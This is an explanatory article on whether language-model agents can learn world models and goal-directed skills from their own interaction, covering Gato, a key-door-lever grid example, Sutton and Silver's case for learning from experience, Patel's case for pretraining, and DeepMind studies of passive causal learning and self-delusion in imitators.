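# What large language models and generalist agents can learn from their own interaction

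## What it means for an agent to learn from interaction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. If a program runs the commands that the network writes and returns the results to it, the network and the program together form an agent, a system that repeatedly observes, acts, and observes the result. Such agents write and test software, play games, operate computers and steer robot arms. Most of what they can do comes from records that people or other machines produced. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent can also find out by itself how unfamiliar surroundings work, get better at reaching goals there, and keep what it learned. They disagree partly because "world model", "planning" and "learning" each have more than one current meaning.

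### From predicting text to acting

Training starts with pretraining, which involves no acting at all. A program cuts a huge body of text into tokens (words or parts of words). The network reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Multiplied together, these step-by-step probabilities give the probability of the whole text:

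$$p(x_0, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

To write, the network picks a token, appends it, and predicts again.

The tokens in this procedure need not be words. A trajectory, the record of one stretch of interaction, is also a sequence, in which observations alternate with acts. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that what a network learns from a trajectory under the same objective depends on which tokens it has to predict. Predicting the acts teaches it what the recorded agent would do next, while predicting the observations teaches it how the surroundings respond. Zhu also cautions that a network can produce plausible sequences and still be wrong about what an unfamiliar act would cause.

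On its own, a pretrained network only continues text. The software that makes it act is the harness, which Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define as everything in an agent except the model. The harness runs a loop. It assembles a text containing the goal, the available actions and what has happened so far, and the model continues the text by naming an action. The harness carries out the action, appends the result and calls the model again, until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, does this in about 100 lines: a loop, one template, one tool, a list of messages and two limits. On a standard set of software repair tasks, it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size.

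The model's context is the text and images it can read when it acts. The model itself retains nothing between calls, so it has a record of its last move only if the harness puts that move back into the context.

### Gato, one network for many tasks

A generalist agent is one agent meant to work in many different environments. The historical example is Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights that Reed, Żołna and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). They converted all the training data into tokens, including image patches, button presses and the torques of robot joints, and trained Gato on 604 tasks. Gato used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It got over half the score of the expert it had imitated on more than 450 of the tasks.

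Gato learned by imitating logged actions and took none of its own during training. The control data came mostly from specialist agents, each of which had learned its own task by reinforcement learning (training that makes actions that led to reward more likely). Reed and colleagues used only text and logged actions as prediction targets, leaving out images and other non-text observations. In Zhu's terms, Gato trained on what to do and got no direct training on what would happen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes nearly the reverse, a language model that predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's action, in settings such as terminals, web pages and Android phones.

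Another limit was that Gato adapted to new tasks from other people's demonstrations, not from its own attempts. Reed and colleagues wanted to put a demonstration of the new task into Gato's context and have it continue from there, but the context held 1,024 tokens and a useful demonstration was far longer. They had to fine-tune Gato instead, training its weights further on examples of the new task. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of blue onto green, it succeeded 60% of the time, against 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. On a boxing game held out of pretraining, the pretraining gave no benefit.

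### A grid with a key, a door and a lever

An agent starts in the left room of a two-room grid and has to reach a flag in the right room. A locked door separates the rooms. A key lies near the agent, on the way to the door, and a lever in a far corner points up. The agent can see all of this but doesn't know what the lever does. The lever controls a bolt that holds the door shut when the lever is down, so the key opens the door only when the lever is up.

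The state $s$ of this grid consists of the agent's square, whether it holds the key, which way the lever points, and whether the door is open. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that act $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the agent is at the door with the key, "use the key" opens the door with probability 1 when the lever is up and 0 when it is down. The same act in the same state can also have more than one possible outcome. In a similar grid in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026), a key drops onto a neighbouring square with probability 0.05 after the agent picks it up.

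A world model is anything in an agent that lets it predict the next state from the current state and an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally as any approximation of $P(s' \mid s, a)$ whose error stays within a fixed bound. It may be a separate module or be spread through the weights of a network that wasn't designed to contain one.

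In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term differently. They ask only whether a simple function can recover the present state of the world from a network's internal activity, and they deliberately set aside the effects of actions. A network could pass that test in the grid by representing "lever up, door shut" without representing what pulling the lever would do. Conversely, they imagine a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. They find it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, but by the definition of Richens and colleagues it has a perfect one. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model. For choosing actions, the transition function is what matters, because the present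 state alone does not show whether to use the lever or the key.

(There is also a cheap way to give every language model a world model. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the act. The transition then consists of appending the token, which is correct and tells us nothing about levers. What people argue about is the transition function of the things that the text describes.)

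### Completing a pattern and making a plan

Pattern completion means taking an action because it resembles what followed similar inputs in the training data. Planning means choosing an action by working out what each alternative would lead to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for planning: the agent forms candidate sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets that evaluation influence what it does.

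Research on text sometimes uses a different test for planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They count a model as planning if a representation of the rhyme word "rabbit" is active before the second line begins and shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. If the model finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, they count it as improvising. This test requires a target fixed in advance but no comparison of where different choices would lead, so a model could pass it and still be unable to plan a route.

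Three agents play in the grid. The pattern completer has seen thousands of games in which a player picks up a key and uses it on a door. One planner has a wrong world model, in which either using a key or pulling the lever opens the door, as in many games. The other planner has the right model, which includes the bolt. Each planner takes the shortest route that its model predicts will work.

In the original grid, all three take the key to the door, the completer out of habit and the planners because the lever is out of the way. We can tell them apart by swapping the key and the lever and starting with the lever down.

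| Agent | Original grid: key near, lever far and up | Changed grid: lever near and down, key far |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern completer | Key, door, flag | Key, door; the bolt holds |
| Planner with the wrong world model | Key, door, flag | Lever; the door stays shut, so it pulls again |
| Planner with the right world model | Key, door, flag | Lever, key, door, flag |

The planner with the wrong model fails even though it plans flawlessly. Until something corrects its model, it will still judge another pull to be the quickest way in. It needs better predictions, whereas the completer doesn't use predictions at all.

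One changed grid is not always enough to distinguish a planner from a pattern completer. A planner whose model had the lever doing nothing would behave here exactly like the completer. A grid in which the door is already open would separate those two, because the planner would walk through while the completer, if it really runs on habit, would fetch the key first. A completer may also succeed at the bolt. People in human writing often find a door stuck and look around for a lever, and a network trained on enough of it may do the same simply by following that pattern, so a fair test needs rules that contradict such stories.

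In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built such grids. A locked door stands between two rooms, and there are three keys. The red key matches the door but does not open it. The blue key opens it for twenty episodes, after which only the green key does, and the agent is not told of the change. In one version the agent must also lift a box in the far room, which it can do only when the door is shut again and its hands are empty. An agent that planned using only the expectations of its language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, solved none of these episodes. Another system used the same language model but turned surprises into explicit rules, tested them by experiment and dropped those that failed. It solved 62% of the episodes before the switch and 95% after it. In a milder version, where ordinary expectations were less misleading, the unaided agent solved about half. The result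 is strong evidence that an agent can repair a wrong world model by acting. It is weaker evidence about the language model, because in these grids the harness derives the rules from logged transitions and applies them without calling the model again.

### Competence at goals, and what success fails to teach

Reaching the flag is one goal, and an agent can get there by rote. Goal-directed competence is the ability to reach many different stated goals in an environment, including ones it has not practised, such as "get the key into the right room, then bolt the door". Richens and colleagues define a goal as a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth as the number of them. Their agent is competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of at most that depth,

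$$P(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\psi \mid \pi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways of acting and $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate. The standard is relative to what is achievable. If the lever jammed for good in half of all games, so that even a perfect agent could bolt the door only half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ would have to manage it in 45% of games. Richens and colleagues go on to prove that competence of this kind, over goals of enough depth, requires a world model.

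An agent that practises a single goal is likely to learn much less. In the original grid, an agent that goes straight for the flag never touches the lever, so even after a thousand wins it has learned nothing about the bolt. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, similarly criticise tests that measure only task success, because a high score may come from a memorised way of playing. Their protocol first lets the agent explore with no goal or reward, resetting the environment any number of times, and only then sets it a task in an altered version of that environment. The task may be to fill in a hidden part of the scene, notice that a rule has changed, or reach a target arrangement. An agent preparing for such tasks has reason to try the lever, and two trials with the key at the door, one with the lever up and one with it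 down, are enough to reveal the bolt.

### Where the lesson stays

An agent that has made those two trials can keep what it found out in three places, which differ mainly in how long they last.

The harness appends the results of an agent's actions to the model's context as soon as they arrive. The model may then act differently even though its weights haven't changed, which is called in-context learning. The effect lasts as long as the harness keeps those results in the context, usually until the end of the session, or for less time if the context fills up and the harness condenses the older parts.

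The harness can also write the finding to a file. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text, searchable structured notes, and small databases as the usual forms. The file lasts beyond the session, until someone deletes or overwrites it, but it affects behaviour only when the harness reads it back, normally by putting it into the context. Wang and colleagues start the record of the current situation afresh with every episode but carry over the tested rules. Because files persist, a note about the blue key does harm from episode 21 onwards unless something removes it.

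Alternatively, further training can put the finding into the weights. The agent then doesn't need to read it back, and it applies in every later session until more training changes it, possibly by accident while teaching something else. Weights normally stay fixed while an agent is in use, so somebody has to collect the trajectories and run the training. Continual learning is the problem of making new lessons last without losing older ones.

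An agent can store what it learns in several places, and removing them one at a time shows which one holds a given lesson. When Wang and colleagues removed the learned rules from their system, its performance fell back to the level of the language model's original expectations. The agent had stored its knowledge of which key opens the door in those rules rather than in its network.

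## The case for learning from experience instead of human text

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, does not count an agent as learning if it saves its discoveries to a file but its network doesn't change. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) pointed out that chat assistants remember things about their users and adapt to their context, he answered that the assistants' weights never change. But his objections to language models begin earlier, with what they learn in pretraining.

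### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton set out the argument in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. Pretraining shows a network situations and what people said in them, so it learns what a person would say next, whereas a world model predicts what will happen next. The people who wrote the text had world models, but Sutton denies that mimicking their words amounts to building one. Patel objected that a language model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer the question well, but refused to call the answer a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model is not surprised if the user responds differently, meaning that nothing in it changes as a result.

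John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton likes this definition. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that predicting incoming tokens does not influence them, and that a real goal has to concern something the system's actions can change.

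Sutton argues that without such a goal, no reply is the right one. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and a prediction about the world is right if it comes true. An agent can check both as it acts. A language model can check its predictions against the actual next word only during training, not once people are using it. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton also argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs.

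Sutton rejected Patel's suggestion that human text at least supplies a prior, a set of initial beliefs for later experience to correct, as many researchers hope. He argued that a prior is a first guess at the truth about something, and that there is no truth to guess at if nothing makes one reply better than another. He concluded from this that language models start in the wrong place.

He also makes a historical argument, from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Over some 70 years, methods that improve with more computation (search and learning) have outperformed methods that rely on what researchers already know. He admits that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and switch to the scalable method later, but he says this has always turned out badly in practice. This is evidence about researchers' habits, and he was speculating when he suggested that they get locked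 into their first approach. Later in the same interview he said the lesson need not hold for the next 70 years.

Sutton's third argument comes from animals. Nobody shows an infant which muscles to move, so it has to try things and see what happens. Javed, Sutton's former student, adds that if he copied Sutton's exact mouth movements for "Paris", he would make a different sound, because his mouth is different. This is persuasive for bodies but much less so for an agent that types commands, since a command copied from a person's record does the same thing whoever types it. Patel's counterexample was seal hunting in the Arctic, which has so many steps that people have to copy it from their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

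### A world too big to learn in advance

Even if a network could learn a true account of the world from text, Sutton and Javed think it would still have to keep learning. According to their big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent in it. The simplest argument for this is that the world contains other agents. If two minds are equally large, neither has room for a complete model of the other, let alone of everything else.

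An agent therefore has to approximate the world very roughly. It does best with an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in, at the expense of other parts. Whenever the agent moves on or its surroundings change, the approximation has to change too, and this process never ends. Patel gave the example of new employees, who become useful by learning what their clients want and how their company works. Sutton took this as support for the hypothesis, since nobody could have taught them all of that beforehand.

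This is a good reason to expect that an agent must adapt while it works. It leaves open where the adaptation should happen, because facts about a client fit perfectly well into a file or the model's context. Javed accepts that some of it can happen there but wants the weights to be able to change as well. He points to people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of how the body is positioned. At first they can't walk at all, and over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A skill that rested on one sense for decades now rests on another, and it is hard to imagine a written note doing that. (Whether the same goes for a network is a separate question, which the analogy can't answer.)

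The hypothesis also explains why Sutton, in the interview with Sequoia Capital, called synthetic data "a big mistake". Synthetic data is training material generated by a program or another model, and AI companies use it because the internet has a limited supply of data. Sutton objects that any program small enough for people to write is too simple to simulate the real world accurately. It can't generate an investor's thoughts, for example, or the wear in a robot's motors. Javed objects that somebody must decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what the right data looks like, whereas the drone could learn from the echoes as it flew.

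The interviewer offered self-driving cars as a counterexample, since many of them did most of their learning in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and repairing it, and asked why the agent shouldn't do that itself. He is happy for agents to learn from simulators that they build from their own experience. Such a simulator is still tiny compared with the world, so its only advantage over one built by engineers is that the agent can correct it when it fails. The argument shows that synthetic data can't replace experience, but the cars suggest that it can greatly reduce how much experience an agent needs.

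### Four features of experience

Sutton published a more accommodating version of his view five months before he spoke to Patel, with David Silver, another former student, best known for the Go program AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement and that agents will have to generate their own data by interacting with their environment. They expect this experience to differ from today's chatbot training in four ways.

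1. It comes in long streams. In a typical chat little or nothing carries over from one episode to the next, while a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice.
2. Actions and observations are grounded in the environment. The agent runs code, operates a computer or points a telescope, and doesn't only exchange text with a person.
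3. Rewards are grounded too, meaning that they measure what an act led to. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it gives an ungrounded reward, and someone who reports how the cake tasted gives a grounded one. An agent that learns only from the first kind can't find recipes that the expert underrates.
4. The agent plans and reasons about experience, using a world model that predicts what its own acts will cause. The health assistant might predict how a user's heart rate would change if it recommended a gym.

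People would still have a say in an agent's rewards. Silver and Sutton sketch a second network that turns a user's goal into a reward by combining measured signals. For the goal "Improve my fitness", the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps, which would be adjusted based on the user's later satisfaction. They also warn against copying human reasoning. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and only experiments could have shown that this was wrong.

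The paper is milder about language models than Sutton is on his own. It describes today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", as a powerful enough foundation for learning from experience. That technology includes more than language models, but they are among the paper's examples. One example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early success of the new era that still began with human data. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Another is the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning. Silver and Sutton also allow an agent to use a language model in its planning, to choose actions or simulate their results. In a footnote, they count adaptation in context as reinforcement learning, as long as it responds to feedback from the environment.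 By that standard, an agent with fixed weights can learn from experience, which Sutton denied a year later.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Both men now run companies built on these ideas. In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI firm of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. In *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (BetaKit, 2026), Sutton says current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The lab wants algorithms that learn from each moment as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a few light bulbs use.

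The name comes from a design that Sutton presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The abstract, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, lists three special features. Every component keeps learning. Every weight has its own step size, which sets how far one new example can move it, and the agent learns these step sizes as well. If most of them are tiny, a new lesson changes only a few weights and leaves older knowledge alone. Finally, the agent keeps building abstractions, in five steps. In the grid with the lever, they might go like this:

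- construct a feature, such as "the lever is up"
- make a subtask of bringing that feature about
- learn a routine that does it, from walking across to pulling the lever
- learn a model of what the whole routine leads to
- plan with that model, treating the routine as a single move

So far this is a research plan. Sutton told Sequoia that he and Javed have "a vision and inklings" of how to carry it out, and that he hopes for much better continual learning in the next couple of years. Javed said that 20 watts is impossible with current technology, since storing a trillion weights would probably take more than that. Sutton replied that ten years of hardware doubling every 18 months would bring a hundredfold improvement, so 2,000 watts would be enough today. Five years, the lower end of Javed's estimate, would bring only a tenfold improvement. Sequoia has a financial stake in the plan's success,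 having co-led an investment of an undisclosed amount in Oak Lab that Javed announced in November 2026 (BetaKit, 2026, *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is much richer. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Four of the six new "cofounders" worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The company aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported that it has chosen Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so it is less thrifty than Oak Lab.

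### What still holds after reinforcement learning

Sutton's argument is strongest against a network trained only to predict text. Most agents now in use have also been trained with reinforcement learning, and the steps of his argument don't apply to them in the same way.

Token prediction doesn't in itself limit a model to predicting people rather than events. As Zhu pointed out, what it learns to predict depends on which tokens it has to predict, and even ordinary text is full of error messages and lab results that record what followed an act. Reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether a model learns to predict events, since an agent can keep winning in the grid without ever trying the lever.

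Training can give a language model the goal it otherwise lacks. If training rewards the model for a correct proof or for code that passes its tests, then some actions are right and others wrong, and the model's actions determine whether it gets the reward. The model also doesn't need to be able to evaluate its own outputs during training, because the proof checker or the tests do that.

The objection to priors then fails as well. A network trained on many stories will expect a key to open a door. Before any reward exists, this is only a guess at what a character would do next. Once the network acts in the grid and gets a reward for reaching the flag, the same expectation becomes a belief about what works, and the bolt shows that it is wrong. Sutton himself says that people can supply prior knowledge wherever reward provides a check, and that check can come after pretraining. The prior may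 still be bad, and experiments are needed to find out.

Patel raised a version of this point, using the example of a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is like standard planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". He explained the difference further in 2026. In a game or a formal proof, we already know the transition function, because the rules determine the next position and the proof checker Lean computes the next state of the proof. An agent in an office or a kitchen isn't given the transition function, so on this view no success in mathematics counts against Sutton's position.

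The distinction is sound, but plenty of work falls between the two. Software responds exactly and repeatably, as a proof checker does, yet an agent has to run an unfamiliar program to find out what it does. Sutton also went too far when he told Sequoia that his field has no example of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped build, did both in Atari games, Go and chess. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself, and that version is much harder to refute.

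Reinforcement learning doesn't answer the complaint about fixed weights, because companies usually finish this training before release. One exception is the coding company Cursor, which Javed credits with continual learning because it updates its autocomplete model with data from its users. But Cursor pools many users' data for each update, and Javed says that the obvious alternative, updating the whole network on one person's latest example, badly damages what it has already learned. Sutton blames the training method. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the problems used in training, but nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to other problems. If he is right, a network that learns only from experience has the same problem, which is why Oak Lab needs new algorithms too.

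By 2026 the dispute over starting points had narrowed considerably. Sutton told Sequoia there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed said companies can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But Javed does not think they could simply switch on Oak Lab's algorithms in an existing model. The algorithms have to learn how to learn while the network acquires its first knowledge, so someone would have to train a new network from scratch.

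## The case for starting from a pretrained model

A network trained from scratch starts with no knowledge of what people have written. Patel thinks agents still need that knowledge, and he argued this in reply to Sutton in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). He grants that a model of what people would say is not a model of the world, but he cares more about whether imitating people helps an agent start learning from the world, and he thinks it obviously does. Companies have used reinforcement learning to train models that write whole applications and win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and he says they could not have done this without a pretrained network. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop heating it because they want to serve it cold.

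### Why trial and error needs a start

Reinforcement learning works on what an agent already does, at least occasionally. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. After each attempt, the simplest training method changes the weights $w$ in proportion to

$$R(\tau)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $p_w(\tau)$ is the probability that the agent takes the actions in it. The part after $R(\tau)$ is the change that would make the agent more likely to act the same way again. If every attempt fails, $R(\tau)$ is always zero and the weights stay where they are.

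An agent that learns only from rewards and succeeds once in a million attempts learns nothing for a very long time. A batch of 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of containing even one success. If each attempt takes ten minutes and the agent makes them one after another, the first reward arrives after 19 years on average. At a success rate of one in fifty, it arrives after about eight hours, and 1,000 attempts yield about twenty rewards. Each reward makes success a little more likely, so the next ones come sooner.

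A little knowledge is enough to get from the first rate to the second. Suppose a task consists of twenty decisions, each between two options. An agent that guesses gets them all right once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or about once in a million. If imitation raises its chance of deciding correctly from 50% to 82%, it gets all twenty right about once in 53 attempts. Real agents choose from far more than two options. If only one ten-token command works, and the agent picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it will produce that command about once in $10^{47}$ attempts.

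Patel also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the reward depends on how well the network predicted the token. This comparison omits an important difference that favours his side. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the right token. A network that guesses a token and gets a reward only if it is right receives, on average, the update $p\,\nabla_w \log p$. Imitation gives it $\nabla_w \log p$, because the training data supply the right token whether or not the network would have guessed it. When $p$ is one in a million, the update from imitation is a million times larger than the average update from guessing.

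The obvious counterexample is AlphaZero, which became a better player than its DeepMind predecessor, AlphaGo, without using the human games that AlphaGo started from. Patel accepts this, and he expects that somebody will eventually find a general method that needs no human start and beats everything before it. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it received rewards from the beginning, because even a game between two terrible players has a winner. A random attempt at a proof or a program has no equally bad opponent to beat, so it fails. Engineers can provide easier practice tasks or reward partial progress, but people are then supplying the start in another way.

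For the longer term, Patel borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened pretraining data to fossil fuels. The supply of fossil fuels is limited, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. On this argument, pretraining is a necessary intermediate step, and Sutton could still be right about where AI development eventually leads.

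Imitation can also lower the chance of success. It makes the approaches that people write about more likely, and so makes others less likely, perhaps so unlikely that an agent never stumbles on them. Patel's own summary of Sutton's position includes the claim that a language model trained on the texts of 1900 would not have come up with relativity. (Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.)

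Starting from a pretrained model also doesn't make trial and error efficient. Patel points out that a model rewarded only for the outcome learns on the order of one bit per episode, and an episode may be tens of thousands of tokens long. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds one time in fifty, the average is 0.14 bits, and if it succeeds one time in a million, the average is about 0.00002. Animals learn from everything they observe along the way. Researchers have told Patel that the obvious equivalent, simply training a model on every token it observes, doesn't work well. He suggests letting the model call further training as a tool and using reinforcement learning to reward it for teaching itself well, but he is "genuinely agnostic" about whether this would work. He also agrees with Sutton that language models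 lack continual learning, and expects that if they reach human-level intelligence first, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Arithmetic like this shows that imitation helps an agent do roughly what people do. Sutton's objection is about finding things out, and it is less clear that anyone can learn to do that from records of other people's actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asking whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments, and then run new ones successfully.

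Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, which influence one another in a pattern that changes with every episode. The agent has five steps in which to set variables to chosen values and see how the others respond. Then a cue names one variable, and the agent has to make its value as high as possible. An expert program produced the training data by setting each variable in turn, working out the pattern, and choosing the best action for the goal. The network learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own until the test.

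Lampinen and colleagues built the training data so that D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D strongly influenced E, and in the hardest of them setting D was the best way to raise E. The network ran the experiments, found the link, used it, and earned close to the highest possible reward. A network that had only learned which variables tend to matter would not have tried setting D. The network's choices also matched the expert's more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that were relevant, the network tested each of those five once and ignored the rest, even for combinations it had never seen.

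In a harder environment, agents learned the task more readily when the network also had to predict explanations during training. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these features counted in each episode, and the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in it. To find out which feature counted, the agent could change an object with a magic wand, pick it up, and see whether a reward followed. The explanations were sentences that accounted for the results, for instance by saying that shape was the feature that counted.

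Explanations could also determine which feature agents learned to use when the rewards were ambiguous. In another experiment, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unusual shape, while those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture.

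Lampinen and colleagues also turned the task into text for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. They gave it four worked episodes in its context, and only two of the three features mattered in those episodes. Chinchilla could then run the experiments and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It had a good deal of help, since it picked from listed options and Lampinen and colleagues had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features.

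The networks learned a procedure from the records, then learned the fact about D and E from their own experiment. This contradicts the claim that an imitator can only repeat what people already know. In the grid with the bolt, the equivalent would be learning from other people's puzzles to try the key with the lever in both positions. A network can learn such a procedure passively because the records contain interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper remain interventional even for someone who only reads the paper. The internet has many records of interventions, such as lab reports and debugging sessions, often with explanations.

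They tested only small environments with few possible experiments, so they don't conclude that watching is enough. They expect agents that also train on their own actions to develop more robust strategies. Laboratories usually pretrain a model and then train it on its own actions, and there is a formal reason to think that the second step is necessary.

### When the expert knows more than the imitator

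The expert with the five variables began each episode knowing only what the learner knew, but people often act on knowledge that the record leaves out. For example, an engineer restarts one server out of ten because a colleague has just phoned to say which one is broken, and the log shows only the restart. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), also from DeepMind, showed what goes wrong when a network imitates such an engineer.

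In their main example a prize is in one of two boxes, a frog is in the other, and the expert always opens the right box. The argument also holds for fallible experts, so let there be two doors and an expert who has inside information and picks correctly 90% of the time. Write $\theta$ for the door with the prize and $a$ for the door that somebody picks. Each door is equally likely to have the prize. A network that has seen many of the expert's games, and now sees the expert pick door 1, should conclude

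$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

This is correct, because the expert's choice is evidence about the prize.

Now the network plays. It has no inside information, and the expert picked each door equally often, so it picks at random. Suppose it picks door 1. If it goes on predicting as before, it treats its own pick like the expert's and gives door 1 a probability of 0.9. It would have given door 2 the same probability if it had picked door 2. The correct probability is 0.5, because a random pick provides no evidence about either door. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

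With two doors, the delusion lasts only until the door opens, but it does more harm when the feedback is unreliable. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds of arm 3 against any other arm to a third. But the imitator also treats its own pull as evidence, and because an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, the pull multiplies those odds by six. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds, so the imitator ends up *more* confident in arm 3 than before. In one run where arm 1 was the best, the imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times.

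A coding agent could make the same mistake. When people write "the bug is in the parser," they have usually checked. If the agent writes this sentence as a guess, and then reads it in its context as it would read an engineer's, it will treat its own guess as evidence that the bug is there.

The cure is to treat one's own acts as interventions. The notation $do(a)$, from the theory of causality, means that the agent set $a$ itself, for reasons unconnected with $\theta$. After an outcome $o$, the two ways of updating are

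$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second line drops $P(a \mid \theta)$, the factor that made the pick count as evidence, so the agent's belief stays at 0.5 until the door opens. The agent still learns from the outcome of its action. In the simulation, two of the three imitators that counted their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm, while all three that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

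A network doesn't need this formula built in, because it can learn the same thing from its own games. The prize is behind the chosen door in about 900 of 1,000 games played by the expert, but in about 500 of 1,000 played by the uninformed network, so a network trained to predict the outcomes of its own games learns 0.5. If it trains on reward alone, the correction appears in its actions, because staying with a poor arm gets less reward than switching. The network does need some way to distinguish its own games from the expert's. If it trained on equal numbers of both without one, it would learn 0.7.

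The games also have to include what happened. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's own text simply goes back into its training data, the next round of training will confirm its delusions. They propose instead that the network makes a choice, an informed expert then reveals the right one, and training corrects the network's prediction of the expert while leaving the network's own choice in the record. This requires an expert who is available during training. They argue that recordings alone, however many there are, can't solve the problem in general without assumptions about what the expert knew.

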